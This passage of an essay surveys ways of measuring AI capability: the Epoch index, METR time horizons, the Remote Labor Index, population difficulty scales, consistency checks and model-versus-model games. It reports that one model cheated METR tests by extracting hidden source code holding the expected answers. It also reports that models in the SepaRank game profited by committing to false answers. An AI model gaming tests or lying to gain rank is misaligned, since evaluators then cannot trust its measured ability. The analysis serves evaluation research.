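| Improvement in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% to 99% | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 1.05 | 0.60 |

If a model reached these scores at regular intervals, its progress would be steady according to the first curve and slowing according to the second. Using many benchmarks helps because each model scores in the middle range on some of them, where the curves agree. But this works only if all the benchmarks have curves of the same shape, apart from difficulty and slope. A test with many easy questions, many very hard ones and few in between would have a curve with a flat stretch in the middle, where a model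 could improve a lot without gaining marks. If each benchmark can have a differently shaped curve, the results determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

Epoch accepts part of this, warning that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Its example is that, when the index was new, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of task models could complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Linear progress on the index would then mean exponential growth in task length, and which scale better represents ability can't be determined from the benchmark results.

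The change from 6 points a year to 14 is harder to explain as an effect of the curve. Removing it would mean shrinking the scale by a factor of 2.3 above about the level of the first reasoning models. It would be an odd coincidence for a distortion to begin there, though less of one if the tests had changed at the same time. Newer benchmarks focus more on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, where reasoning models are strongest, so the index may partly reflect a better match between the models and the tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check.

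That concern is about whether one number can describe a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, calls the assumption that it can over-simplified. The assumption has some support, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that every benchmark put the models in the same order. But *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. Epoch also says that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field, and that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks.

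AGI-Elo, a rating system proposed in 2025, rates each test case as well as each model by treating every attempt as a game between the two. The ECI, by contrast, reduces a whole benchmark to a difficulty and a slope, which hides any faulty questions in it. With ratings for individual questions, a tester could look for ones that weak models answer "correctly" and strong models miss, and check the answer key for those questions first.

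## Human working time and human populations as units of measurement

A score of 174 on the Epoch index means little to anyone who doesn't know the two AI models that anchor it. Other evaluators express a model's ability in human terms, as the hours a skilled person would need for the same task, the share of paid jobs the model does as well as a professional, or the fraction of humanity that could answer the same question.

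### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long the model takes. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

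To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and gives them the same instructions as the models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead. The people it hires have never seen the project, so their times are closer to a new freelancer's than to those of someone who works on the code every day.

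Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the probability of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ is higher for more capable models, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time at which $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, chosen here for illustration, the curve gives these predictions:

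| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 91% |
| 34 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours | 23% |
| 37 hours | 8% |

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which on this curve would be 28 minutes.

GPT-5's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average over tasks on which its success rates differ widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Trying it once on a similar task is therefore a better way to predict whether it can do a particular two-hour job than relying on the horizon.

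Like the Epoch index's formula, this is the Elo formula in another form, with a single task as the opponent. With a slope of 0.6, doubling a task's length is like adding 104 points to an opponent's rating. But METR sets a task's position on the scale by timing people. The time horizon therefore needs no reference model, and its level doesn't drift when new models arrive, though it does depend on which people METR hires.

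### Errors in the human times

If the hired professionals all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but their doubling time would not change. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged, just as adding the same number of points to every rating leaves the differences between ratings unchanged.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in human task times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

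METR also discards failed attempts. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after ten, METR counts it as a three-hour task, although it would probably take a typical professional longer. Allowing for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious, because it would also change the trend. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but lacks the data to check. If the people who did the long tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the short ones, a model with a measured horizon of 10 hours would have a horizon of 20 hours by the standard of the short tasks, and progress would look slower than it was. This is a form of scale stretch, opposite in direction to the one that inflated the Swedish chess ratings.

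The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR replaced its old task set with a larger one, the measured doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied yearly growth in time horizons from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

Even with perfect timings, multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models with a curve that could bend. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were barely harder for the models than two-minute ones. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. From half an hour up to the longest tasks, about 30 hours, the relation was close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale, but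 nobody knows whether it stays straight beyond that.

For some kinds of work, human time hardly predicts difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the time-horizon method to video understanding, where the time a person needed had little to do with whether a model succeeded. Another group found the same on a broad range of economically useful tasks. A time horizon for such work would mean little, even if the human times were measured carefully.

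### Where METR's tasks run out

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, but also advised against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it.

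METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

The difficulty is that the curve has to cross 50% at a length for which METR has few tasks or none. Suppose a test has 30 tasks that take people 16 hours each, and nothing longer. The table shows the horizon implied by a model's success on those 30 tasks, for two slopes. (METR's fit uses all the tasks, so this is a simplification.)

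| 16-hour tasks solved, out of 30 | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 21 | 43 hours | 52 hours |
| 24 | 79 hours | 109 hours |
| 27 | 203 hours | 336 hours |

Solving three more tasks can more than double the horizon, and a small change in slope moves the last figure by over 100 hours. Small decisions by the analysts have similar effects. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

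GPT-5.6 Sol is a more extreme case. In June METR (2026) found that it often broke the rules of the test. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Neither figure is obviously right, since a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly. If the test had included plenty of 50- or 100-hour tasks, the choice of how to count these attempts would probably have mattered much less.

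METR published a new version in November 2026. It adds tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in their full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026, citing The Information).

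METR also tested models on tasks that a program can't grade. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable results. The horizon for tasks that require judgement may be much shorter, if the concept applies to them at all.

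### Tasks too long to time

METR could keep adding longer tasks, but people would have to do them. Four attempts at a task that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, would take 8,000 hours. At $100 an hour, one task would cost $800,000, and METR would need dozens of them.

Timing people on a task also takes as long as the task itself. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about 20 months, so people who started a one-year task today would finish before then. Models would reach 4,000 hours in almost exactly two years, just as people who started a two-year task today were finishing. They would reach ten-year tasks in under three years. Unless progress slows, testers would have to rely on experts' guesses for tasks longer than about two years, even with unlimited funding.

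Some tasks have no measured human completion time. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, dates from 1859, and nobody has proved it without AI. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so it would have no times to average. The total time mathematicians spent on the problem would give only a lower limit. If they spent 1,000 person-years without success, a proof might have taken them 1,500 person-years or 100,000, or they might never have found one.

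A set that includes only tasks people have timed can't contain such work. If a model solved every task in the set, the results couldn't place an upper limit on its horizon or on that of a far more capable successor.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids estimating human time by using projects that freelancers have already completed for pay. An AI agent attempts the same projects, and the index is the share on which judges find its result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

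The freelancers' finished work is an excellent fixed reference. Like the old machines on the Swedish chess list, it will be as good in ten years as it is now, provided the judges keep the same standards.

Human level on this index is probably around 50%, though, rather than 100%. If a second, equally skilled freelancer did the same projects, judges would presumably prefer the first one's work about half the time. The second freelancer's score could be somewhat higher if judges often saw no difference, or lower because clients had already accepted the original work. If we treat each project as a game against the professional, the best agent's deficit shrank from 636 Elo points (at 2.5%) to a near-equal 61 (at 41.3%) in 13 months.

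The comparison with a game assumes that the agent is about equally good at everything. An agent could score 41.3% by doing excellent work on about two projects in five and producing no usable file for the rest. Its score would then measure how many kinds of work it can do, and might stay below 50% even if it were far better than any human at some of them.

A single project can't show that work is superhuman, because the judges only decide whether it reaches the freelancer's level. Suppose one agent matches the freelancer on 95 projects out of 100, and another does work on the same 95 that clients would pay ten times as much for. Both score 95%. The score can still rise after agents overtake the typical freelancer, because a better agent falls short on fewer projects, but the index is saturated once an agent falls short on almost none.

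A tester could set a higher standard by paying for better reference work, up to the best that any professional can do. Beyond that, the only stronger references are other agents' results. Judges could compare two agents' designs for the same building. The resulting ratings would have no upper limit, but they would depend on the judges, as Arena's do. Time and cost are easier to measure than quality. An agent that produces a professional's result for a hundredth of the price is clearly superhuman in cost, though not in quality.

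### Scales for the difficulty of questions

Population scales use the whole human population as the reference group instead of professionals. They build on general difficulty scales from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A written guide describes what a question demands of whoever answers it, with separate scales for 18 dimensions such as logical reasoning, attention and various kinds of knowledge. GPT-4o, a language model, assigns each question a level from 0 to 5 or above on every scale. A long but simple addition might get a high level for attention and a low one for knowledge.

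Once the questions are graded, a tester can plot a model's success rate against the level of one demand and find the level at which that rate falls to 50%, much as METR does with human time. The resulting profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike a rating on the Epoch index. It also helps predict whether a model will succeed on a question it hasn't seen, because the question's demands are known beforehand.

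The written guide serves as the anchor, but a level 3 in reasoning and a level 3 in knowledge need not be equally hard for people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to make them comparable by estimating what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. If that share is $p$, the level is

$$L = -\log_B p$$

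With a base $B$ of 10, questions that 10% to 100% of people can answer are at levels 0 to 1, questions that 1% to 10% can answer are at levels 1 to 2, and with each further level, one-tenth as many people can answer. The base has to come from data. If one person in 64 can answer typical level-3 questions on some scale, the base is 4, because 4 × 4 × 4 is 64. Level 5 on that scale would mean about one person in 1,000, compared with one in 100,000 for a base of 10.

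### From a school test to the whole world

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues used questions from two international school tests (PISA and TIMSS), a public collection of reasoning tests (ICAR), a health study (UK Biobank) and a set written for language models. Fifteen-year-olds in school are not representative of the world's population, which includes toddlers, older adults and people who never learned to read.

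Pollsters correct unrepresentative samples by reweighting. Suppose 80% of a sample finished secondary school, and 70% of those who finished answer a question correctly, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The sample's success rate is 60%. If only 40% of the target population finished secondary school, the corrected rate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%, and the level in base 10 rises from 0.22 to 0.40.

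Reweighting works only for groups that appear in the sample, so a sample of 15-year-olds can't show how many 60-year-olds remember their geometry. Romero and colleagues therefore use a language model to estimate the success rate for the world's population. They give it the question, the observed success rate, and descriptions of the people tested and the world's population. They also tell it to consider factors including schooling, forgetting, ageing and language.

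They checked the method by giving the model one group's success rate on a test, such as that of a particular age group, and asking it to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. With the best prompts, the errors were low and the levels mostly stayed in order. The corrected levels also made different tests comparable, so that difficulty 7 on ICAR matched difficulty 9 on TIMSS. Compared with people, current AI models ranked higher in knowledge than on the other scales.

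That last result is plausible, since a language model is trained on more text than anyone could read. The check is weaker than it looks, because extrapolating from one group of pupils to all pupils is much easier than extrapolating from pupils to humanity. The model may also have seen published results from PISA and TIMSS in training, which would improve its results on the check but not its estimates for the world's population. Any errors it makes about people who rarely appear in its training data will affect every scale.

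### One person in ten billion

The published scales group all levels from 5 upwards together. With a base of 10, level 5 means one person in 100,000, or about 82,000 people alive today, so a scale for superhuman ability would need many more levels. Level 10 would mean one person in ten billion. Since the world has about 8.2 billion people, the expected number who could answer a level 10 question is 0.8. The highest level at which anyone should succeed is about 9.9.

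No test could establish a level of 10 directly. If nobody in a sample of $n$ people answers a question, the true share who can is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If a million people all fail, the question is above level 5.5 with the same confidence. Showing that it is above level 10 would take 30 billion failures, more than three times the world's population.

The higher levels would therefore have to come from a curve fitted to easier questions. Suppose experts can grade questions from 1 to 10 in even steps of difficulty, and tests show that one person in 10 can answer questions at grade 1 and one in 1,000 at grade 3. A straight line through these points on a logarithmic scale makes the people who can answer each grade ten times rarer than at the grade before. But if ability follows a bell curve, the share falls by a larger factor with each grade. The table extends both curves from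 the same two points.

| Grade | One person in, by the straight line | One person in, by the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 69 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 400 billion billion |

At grade 2, where a test could distinguish the curves, they give 1% and 1.4%, but an error in correcting the sample could easily hide that difference. At grade 10 they differ by a factor of more than 40 billion. On the bell curve, one person in ten billion corresponds to a grade of only 6.6. The Swedish chess list had the same problem with ratings above its last results against people, although its engines still played each other.

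The share alone doesn't show what kind of difficulty a question has. A question could be at level 10 because only one person in ten billion is born with the talent to always answer it correctly. It could also be at level 10 because everyone has a tiny chance of success. Anyone can guess a random ten-digit number with a probability of one in ten billion, and doing so takes no ability. Or the answer may be private. If only one person knows where she hid a key, the question of where it is has a level of 9.9. Romero and colleagues ask their language model to allow for specialised knowledge when it estimates the share. This makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't separate talent from luck or access to the answer.

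The time allowed matters as well. Romero and colleagues mean success under exam conditions, but a problem that nobody alive could solve in an hour might be solvable by thousands of people in a year. A level-10 question could therefore take a few hundred hours on METR's scale, or it could have no human completion time because nobody could solve it.

Testers could also use AI models' results to set the higher levels, where people can't supply any. If each level between 2 and 4 lowers the models' success by a regular amount, a tester could define higher levels by further drops of that size. This assumes that questions get harder for models in the same order, and by the same steps, as they do for people. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that human and AI errors are correlated on simple tasks such as anagrams and additions. But a pocket calculator can instantly multiply two twelve-digit numbers,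 a task that would be near level 10 because probably nobody can do it mentally in ten seconds.

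## Tests with no answer key

Much of the work people want from AI systems can't be checked the way a second calculator can check a multiplication. Nobody knows the exact value of most chess positions, the true probability of a war or the best of ten research plans. Testers can still look for contradictions among a system's answers, ask other systems to find errors in them, or have systems set questions for one another.

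### Two values for one position

If White and Black in a chess position trade pieces, sides of the board and the turn to move, the player to move has the same chance of winning as before. An engine that gives this player a 70% chance in one version and 40% in the other is wrong about at least one, and even a beginner who doesn't know the right figure can see that. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used contradictions like this to test systems that people can't grade.

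A consistency check needs a rule connecting questions whose answers nobody knows. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues applied four such rules to Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It searched 400 positions for each evaluation.

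| Change that should leave the value the same | Positions tested | Value moved by more than 0.1 | Value moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

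Leela was consistent most of the time, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is 180. The first row may look worst partly because Fluri and colleagues generated those positions at random and took the largest difference among several versions of each. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance because White could force mate.

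Each failure also sets a minimum size for the error. If two evaluations of the same position differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more, whatever the right value is.

Searching eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, or roughly 1.4 to 1.9 for each doubling. Fluri and colleagues also used a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse, and it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A trained adversary had found the ring attack on KataGo in a similar way. Language models did much worse than chess engines. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible, and GPT-3.5 sometimes became more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the file.

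A consistent error passes every check. Write the engine's evaluation as

$$\text{evaluation} = v + b + e$$

where $v$ is the right value, $b$ is an error that the engine repeats in every version of the position, and $e$ is an error peculiar to one version. Subtracting one evaluation from another removes $v$, which is why nobody needs to know it, but also removes $b$. An engine that overvalues knights will overvalue them in the mirror image too. A programmer could even pass the first check perfectly by averaging the evaluations of all eight orientations of the board, which would leave $b$ untouched.

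Consistency checks can prove that a superhuman system is wrong somewhere, but the failure rate can't measure how good the system is. Although stronger versions of Leela did fail less often, an engine that evaluated every position as a draw would pass all four checks every time.

### Answers that survive criticism

Besides contradictions, a critic can look for steps that don't follow or for counterexamples. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, which counts an answer as correct unless a critic finds an error that somebody can confirm from a short excerpt. The premise is that a person who could never verify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether a counterexample refutes a particular step.

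One model writes a question and its own answer. A second model may first object that the question makes no sense or that the first model's answer is wrong, and the question is void if the objection holds. This stops the first model from winning with impossible questions. If the question stands, the second model answers it or gives up. The first model either accepts the answer or criticises it, and the two may debate the criticism for up to five turns each.

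The models that took no part in the exchange then vote on the criticism. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise a human decides, looking only at the disputed claim. The author wins if the criticism stands or if the other model gave up, and the answering model wins in all other cases, except that results nobody can settle don't count. An answer too obscure to check also loses, so a model can't protect itself by being vague. (A correct proof that no judge can follow could lose for the same reason.)

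Marro and colleagues turn the results into ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{answer survives}) = \sigma(\beta - \alpha - \delta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the answering model's strength, $\alpha$ is the author's strength, and $\delta$ is how much harder this question is than the author's others. If $\beta$ is 2, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the answer survives with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. One unit on this scale equals 174 Elo points. No human has to grade the questions' difficulty, because the fit estimates it from the results. But $\alpha$ mixes two abilities, since an author can win by writing hard questions or by spotting mistakes.

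The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other seven models attempted each question, which produced 2,464 answers. Human judges with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours on the disputes. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence.

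The four strongest models always produced a valid question within five attempts, while GPT-3.5 did so in only 8 of the 44 fields. That left 271 questions and 1,897 results. Ratings fitted to some of the questions predicted 92% of the results on the rest, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answering model would win.

### Two groups of models

The answering ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores in three mathematics competitions. These correlations are limited evidence that the method measures mathematical ability, because the eight models fall into two groups that almost any test could separate. Four scored between 1% and 28% in the competitions, and the other four between 82% and 98%.

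A test that put the four strong models above the four weak ones but ordered each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76 with a competition. Marro and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. The random test would average 0.57 on this measure, and the reported values are 0.66 to 0.71. This means the method put about seven or eight of the 12 pairs within the two groups in the same order as the competitions did, compared with an average of six for guessing.

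The competitions are part of the problem. On one of them, three of the four strong models scored between 94.9% and 95.8%, with margins of error of about four points, so their order was mostly luck and no new test could reliably reproduce it. The comparison shows that the method can distinguish models that are strong at mathematics from weak ones, but not whether it ranks the strongest models correctly.

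### Can a weak judge decide?

Marro and colleagues also wanted to know whether the method would work when the systems being tested are far better than the human judges. They couldn't test that directly, so they replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn, including GPT-3.5, which can hardly do the mathematics. Three of the judges, including GPT-3.5, produced the same ranking of answering models as the original. With each of the other five, one pair of neighbours in the ranking swapped places (a correlation of 0.976 with the original). Marro and colleagues conclude that judging a specific criticism is easier than writing questions or answers, and that the method can tolerate a wide gap in ability between the judges and the systems being tested.

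The counts of how the results came about make this much less impressive.

| How the result was decided | Results |
|---|---|
| The author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The answering model gave up | 78 |
| Six models unanimously upheld the criticism | 566 |
| Six models unanimously rejected the criticism | 10 |
| A human decided | 44 |

(These add up to 1,899, two more than the stated total.) Humans decided only 44 results, or 2.3%, plus 17 disputes over whether a question should count. If a coin toss had settled those 44, about 22 would have changed, or about three of each model's roughly 237 results. The choice of judge could therefore hardly have changed the rankings much.

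Agreement with the human judges on individual disputes is a better test, and Marro and colleagues report that all the weak models agreed with them consistently. Most of these disputes had also divided the panel, so they were probably harder than average. But a judge could often decide without following the mathematics, because judges were instructed to treat any point the answering model conceded in the debate as confirmation that the critic was right.

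In one published example, a model called one mathematical quantity by the name of another and admitted the mistake. Five judges sided with the critic, but GPT-3.5 voted for the model that had made the mistake, while explaining that the criticism was valid. A reader can notice a concession without knowing the mathematics, but a model trained to win such debates might stop conceding.

The comparison also covers only disputes that people could settle, because human verdicts were the standard for judging the weak models. GPT-3.5's agreement with mathematicians is evidence that a judge weaker than the contestants can still be useful, but it doesn't show whether this holds for arguments that even the mathematicians couldn't have followed.

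Missed errors are a more serious problem. The answering models won 1,226 times, and in 98% of those cases the author had accepted the answer. Suppose model A is wrong on 20% of questions and critics find 90% of its errors. It scores 82%. Model B is wrong on 30%, but its errors are subtler and critics find only 30% of them, so it scores 91%. The less accurate model gets the higher rating, and even a perfect judge couldn't correct this, because the judge never sees the errors that critics missed.

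A model far ahead of the others would benefit most from missed errors, since no critic would be good enough to catch its mistakes. Testers could estimate how many errors critics miss by mixing in problems whose solutions a proof checker has confirmed, though the rate might differ on problems that nobody can formalise.

Requiring all six models to agree protects against some mistakes. If each model were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, all six would be wrong together about once in a million votes. But six models would be no better than one at catching a false theorem they had all learned from the same textbooks.

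The method also needs a subject in which wrong answers contain errors that a critic can point to. Marro and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason and leave open whether the method would work for ethics, creative writing or policy, where a bad proposal may contain no false statements.

### Questions that divide the field

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, try to do without a judge. They argue in a shorter account, *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, that using a model as the judge only shifts the problem, because the judge would have to be hard to manipulate and at least as capable as the models it judges. Marro and colleagues would reply that their judges never assess a whole answer, but this difference helps only once a critic has found something to dispute.

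In Han and colleagues' game, SepaRank, one model writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. The other players each state a probability $p$ that the committed answer is yes. Their loss is

$$(p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the committed answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A player who always says 50% loses 0.25 every time. The model that wrote the question earns the variance of the other players' probabilities, so it does best when they disagree. If three of five players say 100% and two say 0%, it earns 0.24. If they all say the same thing, it earns nothing.

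The variance rule is meant to give authors no reward for unfair questions. "What number am I thinking of?" is impossible for everybody else, and so is factorising a huge number the author made by multiplying two secret primes. Sensible players will say 50% to any yes-or-no question about either. One small model, GPT-5.4 nano, did this when asked whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is odd. But the rule only works if players recognise when they don't know the answer. GPT-4o mini was on the wrong side 40% of the time while remaining confident, and its average loss was 0.388, worse than saying 50% to everything. A few players like that will disagree even about a number nobody could guess, so the author can still be rewarded for asking about it.

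A question writer can also widen small differences between players by combining questions. Suppose one player is 99% sure of each of 20 independent statements and another is 90% sure. Asked whether all 20 are true, the first should say 82% and the second 12%. Han and colleagues think this may be a fair way to make a question harder, and they may be right, but it also makes a slight difference in confidence look like a large difference in ability.

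Eleven models played ten games of 20 rounds for each of two kinds of question. In one kind, the model setting the question wrote a short computer program and committed to its output. In the other, it could ask anything in ordinary language. Five of the other ten models answered each question. To save money, all the models were run with little or no reasoning. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both kinds of game, and GPT-4o mini came last.

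The scores had a correlation of 0.94 with an average of ordinary benchmarks, which is striking for a game in which the players made up all the questions. Correlations with single benchmarks ranged from 0.61 for a set of school mathematics problems to 0.95 for Winogrande, a test of common sense. The overall figure is weaker evidence about the order of closely ranked models, because with 11 models a rank correlation would still be 0.95 if five separate pairs of neighbours swapped places. The order also depends on the settings, since Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly with reasoning turned off but better in a later run with it on.

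### When lying pays

In 87% of cases, the models committed to the answer their program actually gave. When they committed to a wrong answer, they earned 2.4 times as much for the question. Han and colleagues suggest that a false commitment separates players who simply work out what the program does from players who expect a trick. It probably also helps the model that made it because the game ranks players against one another. A false commitment raises the losses of everyone who trusted it but not those of the model that made it, since models don't answer their own questions.

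GPT-5.5 had the best score and was the least honest. It repeatedly used the same kind of question and alternated true and false commitments. Claude Opus 4.8 placed lower than expected. It was honest 97.5% of the time and put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, which presumably helped its rivals agree.

Other players adapted. After one model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to no, Qwen 3.7-Max chose to answer 50% to every later question from that model. Another model kept asking whether the year was 2025 and committing to yes, although it was 2026. Based on this pattern, Kimi K2.7 predicted yes with certainty, which was the best play and did not depend on knowing the date.

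Han and colleagues regard understanding the other players as part of intelligence, and predicting what a liar will do does take intelligence. But the score combines the ability to solve problems with the willingness to deceive, so two equally able models can get different ratings because one developer trained its model to be more honest. If developers began training models to play SepaRank, more models would probably learn to lie.

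With programs, a tester could run the code and cancel every false commitment. The game was designed for open questions, though, where nobody may know which commitments are false. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, instead uses peer prediction, a method from game theory that gives models a reason to answer honestly when nobody can check the answers. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what other models will say. This method also has trouble with shared errors, because models that make the same mistake can predict one another's answers very well.

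### A lead the field can't measure

SepaRank also gives authors little reason to write questions at the limit of what models can do. If only one of five players can solve a problem, and it gives 100% while the others give 50%, the author earns 0.04. That is a sixth of the 0.24 earned by a question that splits the players into two confident groups. Authors therefore do better by separating weak models from mid-level ones. Han and colleagues propose choosing the strongest players more often as the game goes on, which would increase the reward for separating them.

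This wouldn't help a model far ahead of the others. If it asked a question that only it could answer, every other player would say 50% and it would earn nothing. When it answered other models' questions, its loss couldn't fall below zero. Its score would show that it was the best player, but not by how much, just as a chess engine that wins every game has no finite rating.

### Scores that float

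Neither method has an anchor. Marro and colleagues set the average answering rating to zero. If a model rated 1,000 points below average leaves their group of eight and one rated 600 above it joins, the average rises by 200 points. Setting it back to zero lowers the other seven models' ratings by 200 each, even though those models haven't changed.

SepaRank's scores are less firmly anchored. In each round, Han and colleagues standardise the scores across the models being compared by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. They do this separately for writing questions and for answering them, average the two results, and add up the rounds. The table shows this calculation for three invented models' losses, with the sign reversed so that a higher score is better.

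| Model | Loss in 2026 | Standardised score | Loss in 2027 | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | −1.22 | 0.12 | −1.22 |

B and C have almost caught up with A, but all three scores are the same as before. They would also be the same if every model had improved by an equal amount. So SepaRank scores of 20 in one year and 30 in another can't show whether models have improved.

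Scores from different years can be compared only through models that took part in both years. One shared model would be enough to fix the level of Marro and colleagues' ratings, though several would be safer. SepaRank needs at least two, because its unit changes as well as its level. Even those may not be enough, because a model earns points by dividing the particular players it meets. With a different set of players, different questions can earn points, and the gap between the same two models can change.

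*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates 39 language models by their results in games, sets the level of its ratings by the average of a frozen group of models, so adding new models doesn't shift it. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, has a rating between 416 and 432 with 95% confidence. Marro and colleagues could do something similar with their old questions if new models hadn't seen them and the same critics were still available to attack the answers. Companies withdraw models, so testers would be wise to include some whose weights are public.

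### Models as judges of research

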